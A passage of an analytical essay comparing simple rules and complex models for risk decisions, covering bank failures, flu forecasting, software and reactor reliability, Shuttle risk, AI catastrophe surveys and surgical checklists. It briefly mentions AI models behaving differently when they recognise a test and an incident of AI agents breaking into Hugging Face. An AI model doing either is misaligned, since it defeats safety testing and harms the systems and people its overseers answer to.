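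Aikman and colleagues, who included researchers from the Bank of England and Gigerenzer's institute, extended the work on large banks. They examined 116 banks, 42 of which failed, across 25 countries. For each of 11 indicators, they found the cut-off that best separated failures from survivors. The leverage ratio cut-off correctly flagged 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors. Risk-based capital and the more complex measures of stable funding did worse.

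They then built a fast-and-frugal tree from four indicators:

1. If the leverage ratio is below 4.1%, raise a red flag.
2. Otherwise, if the bank's stock-market value is less than 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets, raise a red flag.
3. Otherwise, if the bank has borrowed less than about $177 billion from financial institutions and markets, give it a green flag.
4. Otherwise, give it a green flag if its loans are less than 1.4 times its deposits, and a red flag if they are not.

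The Swiss bank UBS, which needed rescuing, gets a red flag at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%. Its figures for the second and fourth questions looked healthy, and in a regression they might have offset the bad one. The American bank Wachovia passes the first two questions, misses a green flag at the third because it borrowed heavily, and gets one at the fourth. It collapsed partly because it held many risky mortgages, which none of the tree's questions cover.

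The tree caught 82% of the failures but raised false alarms for 50% of the survivors. It caught roughly three more failures than the leverage ratio alone and raised roughly 11 more false alarms, so it is worth using only if missing a failure is more than about three times as bad as raising a false alarm. To compare trees with logistic regression, the researchers repeatedly fitted both to 70% of the banks and tested them on the other 30%. The two methods did about equally well, and which one did better depended on the indicators included.

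All of these large banks went through the same crisis, so their failures were not 42 independent events. An indicator that worked well in 2008 could miss a crisis with a different cause. Aikman and colleagues also chose the four indicators after seeing which had done best across the whole group, so the comparison tests how well each method combines good indicators. It is weaker evidence on whether anyone could have picked those indicators in 2006.

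In a separate simulation, researchers used default records from 1920 to 2011 to study how much capital banks should hold against corporate loans. They compared simple fixed charges with a model in which the bank estimates default rates from the previous five years. Regulators designed the model's formula so that losses would exceed capital once in 1,000 years. In the simulation, this happened about ten times as often for a typical large bank's loans, because the estimates fell after a few calm years and the required capital fell with them. Losses never exceeded capital under the fixed charges. These charges required more capital on average, but one of them still did better than the model after the researchers scaled it to require the same amount.

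For the riskiest loans, the model did better. Losses exceeded capital in about 6% of years, compared with 19% and 30% under two versions of the fixed charges. However, the model required two to three times as much capital. The researchers also improved the model by adding a short rule that no estimated default rate could fall below half its historical average. With that floor, losses on all but the riskiest loans never exceeded capital, and the banks generally needed less capital than under the fixed charges. The simulation did not account for banks trying to choose inputs that made their loans look safer.

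### Predicting flu from last week's figure

Google Flu Trends is a well-known failure of a complex model. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. The model missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, so the engineers increased the variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015.

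Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google Flu Trends with a rule they call the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Another version of the comparison used the figures first published each week, which are closer to what a forecaster would have known. In that version, the average errors were 0.27 points for the rule, 0.42 for Google Flu Trends, and nearly two for always predicting zero.

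A regression that used only last week's figure, with two estimated parameters, did as well as the rule on the final figures and slightly better on the first-published ones (0.24). Both the regression and the rule used the latest official count, which Google's model lacked.

Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, argues that the recency heuristic succeeded because it adapts, not because it is simple. If the average level of flu suddenly jumps, someone using last week's figure makes one large error and then recovers. A forecaster whose model assumes the old average keeps making the same error until somebody notices. But complex models can also be adaptive, and a simple rule can adapt too slowly. During an epidemic in which cases double every week, the recency heuristic predicts half the true number every time. In a reply to their critics, Katsikopoulos,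 Şimşek and colleagues (2022) proposed the trend-recency heuristic, which also takes the latest trend into account.

Castle also denies that models with many variables must overfit. A forecaster with 10,000 possible variables and only 100 observations can require very strong evidence before keeping a variable. At a significance level of 0.0001, the forecaster would keep only about one irrelevant variable on average, but such a strict test will also reject some variables that matter.

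### Discarding information or giving it less weight

Most of the comparisons so far set a rule that ignores some information against a model that uses the data without adjustment. The two approaches can also be combined. In the example of the two offices, the firm could start from the shared average and move part of the way towards each office's own average. After $n$ days, the ideal fraction is $n/(n+18)$. After four days the firm should move 18% of the way, which gives an error of 5.3, slightly better than the 5.5 from ignoring the difference between the offices. After 18 days it should move halfway, which gives an error of 1.5, compared with 2.0 from using either average alone.

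Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors*, proved a similar result for tallying and take-the-best. Bayesian inference starts with prior beliefs and revises them as data arrive. The stronger the priors, the less effect the data have. Both heuristics are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors. Weaker priors produce a continuous range of methods, with ordinary regression at the far end. In their simulations, priors of intermediate strength always gave the best predictions. They concluded that heuristics work well when their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment, and that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it.

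This is the most serious challenge to the claim that ignorance itself helps. How much it matters in practice depends on whether anyone can find the right weight. The firm's ideal fraction depends on how different the offices really are, which the firm doesn't know. If it moved halfway after only four days, its error would be 5.9, worse than if it had ignored the difference. A forecaster with plenty of data can try several weights and see which predicts best, but with very little data the choice of weight is a guess, and the crude rule may be nearly as good.

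*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) gives a different reason to stop early, which applies when a reasoner is unsure how reliable the evidence is. Bogdan proves that under certain conditions the best policy is to stop after a limited number of cues, and that under stricter ones this policy matches take-the-best exactly. The proof doesn't contradict Parpart, Jones and Love, because it also penalizes the reasoner for committing to a view of how reliable its beliefs are, which a goal of accuracy alone would not do.

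Bogdan tested the idea on seven language models by varying how long they reasoned before answering. On questions with deep uncertainty, such as forecasts of one-off events, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. It did not have this effect on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clearest in capable mid-sized models, weaker in the two most advanced ones, and absent or reversed in the two weakest.

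Hospitals have enough data to give complex models a fair test. Many use early-warning scores to spot patients who are about to deteriorate. One of these, NEWS2, is a weighted tally in which a nurse gives points for abnormal breathing, pulse, temperature and a few other signs, and adds them up. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson et al., 2024) compared six scores on more than 360,000 hospital stays in the United States. It measured how well each score ranked patients who deteriorated above those who didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. eCART, a machine-learning model, scored about 0.90 and NEWS2 scored 0.83, but the Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial AI score, reached only 0.81.

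A good model therefore beat the tally by a wide margin, while a worse one lost to it. Edelson has a financial interest in eCART, so independent comparisons would be useful. The study is still evidence against a general preference for simple rules where records are plentiful. But a hospital that buys a complex score without testing it against the simple one could end up worse off.

### Which conditions hold for AI

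These results suggest four questions about a deployment decision: how many comparable past cases there are, how stable the situation is, how much the cues overlap, and how serious each kind of error would be.

Some deployment decisions provide many more cases to learn from than others. A developer tuning a classifier that blocks dangerous requests can collect thousands of labelled examples and test it on new ones. This resembles the hospital problem, and a fitted model should usually beat a short rule. Decisions to release whole models are much closer to the bank problem. Irregular's hacking challenges reveal a lot about GPT-6 Astra, but Astra is only one case for predicting how much harm follows from a given test score. Google had a similar problem with flu, since its 50 million queries covered only about four winters.

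Risk models like SaferAI's don't fit their numbers to past cases, so they can't overfit in the usual sense. They still have variance, because a different panel of experts would have given different answers. Suppose that each of the seven factors in the earlier ransomware example is typically out by a factor of 1.5, and that the errors are independent. The total would typically be out by a factor of

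$$1.5^{\sqrt{7}} \approx 2.9$$

A model with fewer factors might be more accurate even if it left out a real risk factor. SaferAI could check this by having two panels separately estimate the same scenario and comparing the totals.

When a few measurements exist, the floor from the banking simulation looks useful. A firm that assumed an attack success rate of zero because Claude Opus 5 had resisted every attack in a browser test would be making the same mistake as the banks that stopped accounting for defaults after a few calm years. A floor of half the success rate against earlier models would prevent this. However, default rates rise again in the next recession, whereas models may have become permanently harder to fool, in which case the floor would overstate the risk.

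AI systems also change quickly, which weakens any method that relies on old data, including short rules with old numbers in them, such as the EU's compute threshold. Predicting the next model's performance from the latest one's adapts better, but it has the weakness that Castle identified in epidemics. Anyone who expected Astra to match its predecessor on Irregular's challenges would have underestimated it by more than half.

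Overlap between cues matters most for capability tests. A model that does well on one hacking benchmark will probably do well on another, so a developer may lose little by relying on the best one or by counting how many the model passes. By contrast, each of the three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two contributes something that the others don't. The rule works as a fast-and-frugal tree, in which the developer checks one property at a time and approves the agent as soon as one is absent.

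But the evidence that such trees predict well comes from cases where researchers had checked the cues against outcomes. Meta derived its rule from how prompt injection works, so the argument for it is causal, and the trees' success with heart patients or banks isn't evidence that the rule is accurate. Companies that run many agents could test the rule by recording which agents attackers compromise and comparing how well the rule and a fitted model predict those compromises.

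The costs of errors matter because squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and deployment decisions rarely should. If a miss costs $M$ and a false alarm costs $F$, a decision-maker who wants the lowest expected cost should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for blocking is a probability of 1%. If it is only three times as bad, the cut-off is 25%. With a fitted model, each firm can set its own cut-off by changing one number, but the designer of a short rule has to choose the balance between misses and false alarms in advance for every firm.

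## Can the chance of a rare AI disaster be estimated?

If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for blocking falls to a probability of about one in a million. Worse possible disasters therefore require estimates of smaller probabilities, usually from fewer past cases. An analyst can test the system, build a model from the failure rates of its parts, or ask people for their judgement. Engineers have decades of experience with the first two methods.

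### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system has the same probability $p$ of failing on each of $n$ independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

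By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in $n$ trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. This formula gives the earlier limit of 2.3% for Claude Opus 5, which had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. The true rate could be much lower, but the test can't show that it is.

This arithmetic matters in a Utah pilot that the company Nolla Health began in October 2026, which lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which runs up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect. Moving to the next stage requires 95% agreement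 with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

If no patient has a serious adverse event, the rule of three puts the rate of such events below 3% after 100 patients and below 0.6% after 500. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the "next approximately 500" patients, which would bring the total to about 600 and the second limit to 0.5%.) These limits may be low enough for acne creams. But 500 patients without a death would be poor evidence about a drug that killed one patient in 1,000, because there would be about a 61% chance that all 500 survived.

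The first limit is also weaker than it looks. Since two physicians check each of the first 100 prescriptions, a clean record shows that the AI and the doctors are safe together. The agreement rate is better evidence about the AI alone, but 95 agreements in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 89% to 98%.

Doctors also disagree with each other, which makes it hard to say what counts as a failure. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes an earlier trial in which an AI renews existing prescriptions. The first physician to review each case agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one physician had approved 97%. The system would therefore pass a 95% standard only if second opinions count. For another company's renewals, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than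 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

Releasing a product in stages limits the damage from risks that testers don't yet know about. After $n$ clean cases, a next stage of $k \times n$ cases should bring no more than about $3k$ failures on average, if the true failure rate is within the limit. Going from 100 patients to 500 adds 400 cases, so Nolla would be accepting an average of up to about 12 serious reactions. A regulator could decide that this is tolerable for a skin treatment, but the same reasoning doesn't help when a single failure would be an epidemic.

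### Hundreds of millions of miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then having about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a company would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

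without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, if it was similar to the human one, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving before they put the cars on sale.

Ten years later, Waymo has driven nearly that first distance by running driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

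More detailed figures from Waymo, covering 220.6 million miles to March 2026, imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 50. Luck could not plausibly explain the difference. With three crashes observed, the expected number is unlikely to be above nine, which would still be more than 80% below the human figure.

The comparison depends on Waymo's choices. It takes human crash rates from police records in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found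 a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the result doesn't show how safe they would be on a snowy mountain pass.

Within those limits, a city deciding whether to allow the taxis can use the numbers directly, without a rule of thumb about whether computers should drive.

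Evidence on deaths alone is still limited. Waymo groups them with serious injuries. Even if there had been no deaths in 270 million miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate that RAND used. With one death, the distance needed to show a rate below the human one rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles. A city can reasonably infer that deaths have fallen too, because the same kinds of crash cause deaths and serious injuries. That inference from common harms to rarer ones is fairly safe for cars but much less safe for AI misuse, where there is no obvious reason why the number of small frauds should predict the number of engineered epidemics.

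### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft designers face a stricter standard, under which a failure that would bring down an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a piece of flight software meets this standard would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

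Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), and found none. One idea was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and do so independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million runs. But programmers tend to find the same things difficult. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs written to one specification and found that they failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. Measuring how often the versions fail together takes about as much testing as the original problem, because the rates are so low.

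Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how confident a person should be after $t$ hours without a failure. For someone who starts out with no preference between possible failure rates, the chance of surviving another $x$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for } x \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t}{t+x}$$

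After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. The chance of a billion is about one in a million.

An engineer who starts with good reasons to trust the software can be more confident, but most of her confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from testing. Suppose she is 90% sure that the software fails once per billion hours, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it fails once per 100,000 hours. After 10,000 hours of continuous testing without a failure, which takes more than a year, the 10% falls only to about 9%. Her expected failure rate is still roughly 900 times the target of one per billion hours, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she has misjudged the software.

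Unlike aircraft engineers, developers of language models can run a million tests in a short time. If a million independent exchanges produced no failures, developers could put the failure rate below three in a million. But a product that handled a billion exchanges a month could still fail up to 3,000 times a month.

Independent trials are also hard to obtain. If a tester makes 10,000 prompts by filling in 100 templates, and all the prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 100 trials. The upper limit on the rate of bad answers is then 3%, not 0.03%. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is false if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A disaster also generally requires somebody to act on a bad answer and other defences to fail, so even a perfectly measured rate of bad answers would not be the probability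 of a disaster.

### The record of reactor risk models

Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty, since they could not measure by experiment how often reactors melt down. The best-known attempt to calculate the rate was the US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. His team drew event trees, which start from a mishap such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They used fault trees to work backwards from the failure of a system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. They then combined the parts' failure rates to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

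In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis said that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But the group couldn't tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

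Two months later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. American commercial reactors had run for between 400 and 500 reactor-years by then, so WASH-1400's figure implied only about a 2% chance that one would have melted down already. A single accident is weak evidence that the figure was too low.

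In another way, the accident supported the study. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks that most worried regulators, and Three Mile Island involved both a small leak and human mistakes. But the team had mostly modelled operators forgetting to do something, and had largely missed operators doing the wrong thing because they misunderstood what was happening.

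By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. There had been three major accidents with melted cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, where three reactors melted. At one meltdown per 20,000 years, the expected number of accidents was 0.7, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. Rasmussen's team had studied American designs, however, and leaving out Chernobyl raises the chance of a result this bad to about 16%. The record therefore suggests that the figure was optimistic, without proving it. (Counting lesser accidents at early and experimental reactors would make it look worse.)

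Lower estimates fit the record much worse. If the average had been one in 100,000, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about one in 2,200. Suvrat Raju, a physicist, concluded in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) that the record contradicts the industry's calculations at a very high confidence level.

Fukushima also illustrates a common reason such models underestimate risk, which is that they leave out events that can disable several safeguards at once. A single tsunami knocked out most of the backup power for several reactors. Suppose a plant has two generators, each with a one-in-100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance of a flood that disables both, the chance of losing both becomes about 11 times as high. An analyst who left out the flood would underestimate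 the risk by that factor even after measuring each generator perfectly.

Near misses offer a way to learn without waiting for disasters. An analyst lists the incidents over $T$ years of operation, estimates for each one the probability $q_j$ that it would have gone on to become a disaster, and calculates

$$\text{rate} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_j q_j$$

In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka estimated that the rate of severe core damage in American reactors from 1969 to 1979 was one case per 220 to 600 reactor-years, at least 30 times WASH-1400's rate of meltdowns. Industry reviewers thought that was much too high. No American power reactor has melted down since, but the industry also changed its equipment and training after Three Mile Island, so nobody can be sure how much of that record is due to those changes and how much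 to the estimate having been too high.

AI developers could keep similar records. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be an obvious entry. Somebody would then have to estimate how likely that incident was to become a catastrophe, but AI has no equivalent of reactor physics on which to base the estimate.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA's managers made a much worse estimate for the Space Shuttle. After Challenger broke up in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, the physicist Richard Feynman investigated how the agency had judged the danger. He found estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that ranged from roughly one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that, at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

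The 24 successful flights before Challenger did not support that figure. By the rule of three, they showed only that the loss rate was probably below about 12%. A range safety officer had looked at almost 2,900 previous rocket launches and found 121 failures, about one in 25. After allowing for early rockets and the extra care taken over the Shuttle, he estimated a rate of about one in 100. Though crude and based on different vehicles, his estimate was far closer to the eventual rate of two shuttles lost in 135 flights, or one in 68.

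The loss of the space shuttle Challenger was enough to show that one of the two risk estimates was far more plausible than the other. A first loss on the 25th flight is nearly 800 times as likely if the risk per flight is one in 100 as it is if the risk is one in 100,000. But seven people died in that accident, and nobody would accept a disaster that kills millions as a way to get similar evidence.

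### Forecasting harm from AI

AI has no equivalent of those 2,900 launches, so most published estimates of catastrophe come from asking people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

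| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Expecting more capable AI to be more dangerous is coherent. But putting a single number on the risk also requires estimating how fast AI will progress, and forecasters have a mixed record on that.

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median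 date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters' main failure was on Cybench, where their predictions were 20 percentage points too low. This matters for risk modelling because Cybench is one of the two hacking tests that SaferAI uses to estimate cybercrime.

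Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities have not necessarily underestimated its harms, because harm depends on both those abilities and their effects on the wider economy. AI's abilities have exceeded forecasts, but Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. An expert could underestimate how fast AI will progress and overestimate how bad the consequences will be, and the two errors would partly cancel.

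People may not have stable opinions on such small probabilities. A critical essay, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), reports that in a 2023 survey on existential risk by the same institute, rewording a question changed the estimated probability 750,000-fold. That is an extreme case, and a panel of specialists may be steadier, but specialists are uncertain too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across all questions to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Averaging over more experts reduces the effect of individual quirks but does not reduce the uncertainty they share.

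AI systems might eventually forecast better. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well this carries over to conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chances of another. Deployment decisions depend on conditional questions, because the developer wants to know how much releasing the model would change the chance of harm.

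Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions will have answers soon. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Experts also predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, or $70 billion if it is rapid. Forecasters who get these questions right will deserve more trust on cybercrime and medium-sized accidents. They may not deserve more trust on the death of a tenth of humanity, for the same reason that we may learn little about epidemics from small frauds.

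### What a poor number can still do

Defenders of quantitative models can accept most of this and still want estimates, because even a bad estimate exposes assumptions and helps rank dangers.

WASH-1400 is good evidence for the argument that risk estimates are useful because they expose their assumptions. Its overall probability was unreliable, but it drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, and regulators would have done well to act on that before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. NASA management's figure of one in 100,000 for the chance of losing a Shuttle was not useful in this way, because there was no calculation behind it for engineers to examine. The safety officer's estimate did have a calculation behind it, so a critic could ask whether old rockets were a fair comparison and how much the Shuttle's better parts should lower the risk. The argument therefore applies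 to numbers with a published derivation, and much less to a bare percentage from a survey, which exposes few assumptions.

Ranking AI risks is less reliable than its defenders suggest. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), 272 specialists from 37 countries helped to set priorities among AI risks, and such exercises are useful only if the order is roughly right. If two estimates are each typically off by a factor of ten and their errors are independent, a danger that appears ten times as large as another is actually the smaller one about 24% of the time. If it appears 100 times as large, the order is wrong about 8% of the time. The gap between Righetti's estimate for AI-assisted epidemics and the one for computer worms lies between these two cases, so that ranking is probably right but far from certain. A ranking also leaves out any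 danger that nobody listed.

A rough estimate can settle a decision if it is far enough from the limit. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the median expert's estimate of 2% under slow progress is about 2.7 in 10,000 a year, and the 10% under rapid progress is about 14 in 10,000. Both are over a limit of one in 10,000 a year, so a government that applied that limit to AI as a whole would not need to know which scenario was right. Applying it to one company's release is harder, because someone must first decide how much of the total risk that release adds. People may also set their limits differently. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 61% of the respondents who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

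The numbers are least useful for showing that a disaster is sufficiently unlikely. To show by testing that the failure rate is below the cut-off for blocking, a developer needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3(F+M)}{F}$$

clean trials, where $M$ is the cost of a miss and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, about 3,000 trials are enough. If it is a million times as bad, the developer needs about three million, all independent and all realistic.

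Limiting the damage can be easier than measuring the probability. If a firm caps an AI agent's payments at $1,000 a day and the agent can't change the cap, the firm knows roughly the most that a day's failures can cost. It may then need only a few thousand tests. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such cap, because it can't control what other people connect the model to.

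## Do people follow rules they can remember?

A cap on an agent's payments still works if everyone at the firm has forgotten it. But most short rules depend on a person to apply them, often someone who is busy and would prefer a different answer. Defenders of short rules argue that such a person is more likely to follow a memorable rule than a long procedure or a calculation.

How much harm a rule prevents depends on two quantities:

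$$\text{share of harm prevented} = c \times e$$

Here $c$ is the chance that people follow the rule in the cases where it matters, and $e$ is the share of the harm in those cases that they avoid by following it. Making a rule easier to remember can raise $c$ but not $e$.

### Checklists in hospitals

Bacteria can get into the blood through a central venous catheter, a tube that doctors insert into a large vein. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, tested a programme built on five preventive steps: washing hands, using full sterile coverings, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding insertion at the groin where possible, and removing catheters patients no longer need. In 103 intensive care units, most of them in Michigan, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of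 catheter use to zero within three months. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rate was 66% below its starting level after 16 to 18 months.

All five steps were already official advice, and the programme added measures to help staff follow them. Each unit trained a doctor and a nurse to lead the effort and kept the supplies together on a cart. Staff used a checklist and stopped any colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. They also received their own infection figures every month. Even doctors who remembered the rule couldn't follow it without the disinfectant chlorhexidine, so the researchers asked hospital chief executives to stock it. Only 13 of the 67 hospitals had been including it in their catheter kits.

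Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested the World Health Organization's checklist for operations in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009). The surgical team confirms its 19 items aloud in three stages, before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They followed 3,733 patients before hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards, in eight hospitals from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

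Neither study had a control group, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. In Michigan, 48 of the 103 units supplied no figures from before the programme, and all of them were introducing other safety measures at about the same time. England later copied the programme. *'Matching Michigan'* (Julian Bion and colleagues, 2013) reports that infections there fell by more than half, but they were already falling, and the decline didn't speed up after staff received the training.

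Haynes and colleagues recorded whether surgical teams carried out six of the safety steps. At one hospital, teams did all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, since the hospital hadn't held them before. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, but that doesn't rule out the effect, because the teams knew about the study either way.

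### Why Ontario saw so little change

A larger test came when the government of Ontario began requiring hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

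This result doesn't rule out a useful benefit. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, but not with the near-halving seen in the eight hospitals. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes of each team's time.

Supporters of the checklist suspected box-ticking. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these were their own figures. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers Lucian Leape's editorial on the study. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, thought that surgery was "not there yet". In a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Deaths fell among patients whose teams had completed it but not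 among the others. Urbach and colleagues warn against reading much into that difference. A team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the checklist, so those patients may have been more likely to die anyway.

Another explanation is that Ontario's hospitals adopted the checklist without the support that came with it elsewhere. The province required no formal team training, whereas the other studies with large effects had combined a checklist with extensive training or used a much longer checklist. But 97 of the 101 hospitals did run some educational programme, so any difference in training was one of intensity.

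Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain. Their death rate before the checklist was less than half that of the eight hospitals, partly because most of their patients went home the same day. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, a review of 25 studies found fewer complications with the checklist in poorer settings but no apparent effect in developed countries. In several of those studies deaths fell but complications didn't, so it's hard to see how the checklist could have saved lives.

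The dispute over the Ontario study became heated. Critics objected to its methods in an article published by Longwoods and feared that publishing the study would harm patients. One of them had travelled across Canada helping hospitals introduce the checklist, so he knew the subject well but was hardly neutral.

More studies of the same kind are unlikely to settle the matter. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) reports that few researchers have described how teams go through the checklist. The more recent *Safety of surgery* assesses the quality of pooled analyses and found only three on the WHO checklist that met its criteria.

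### Two randomised trials

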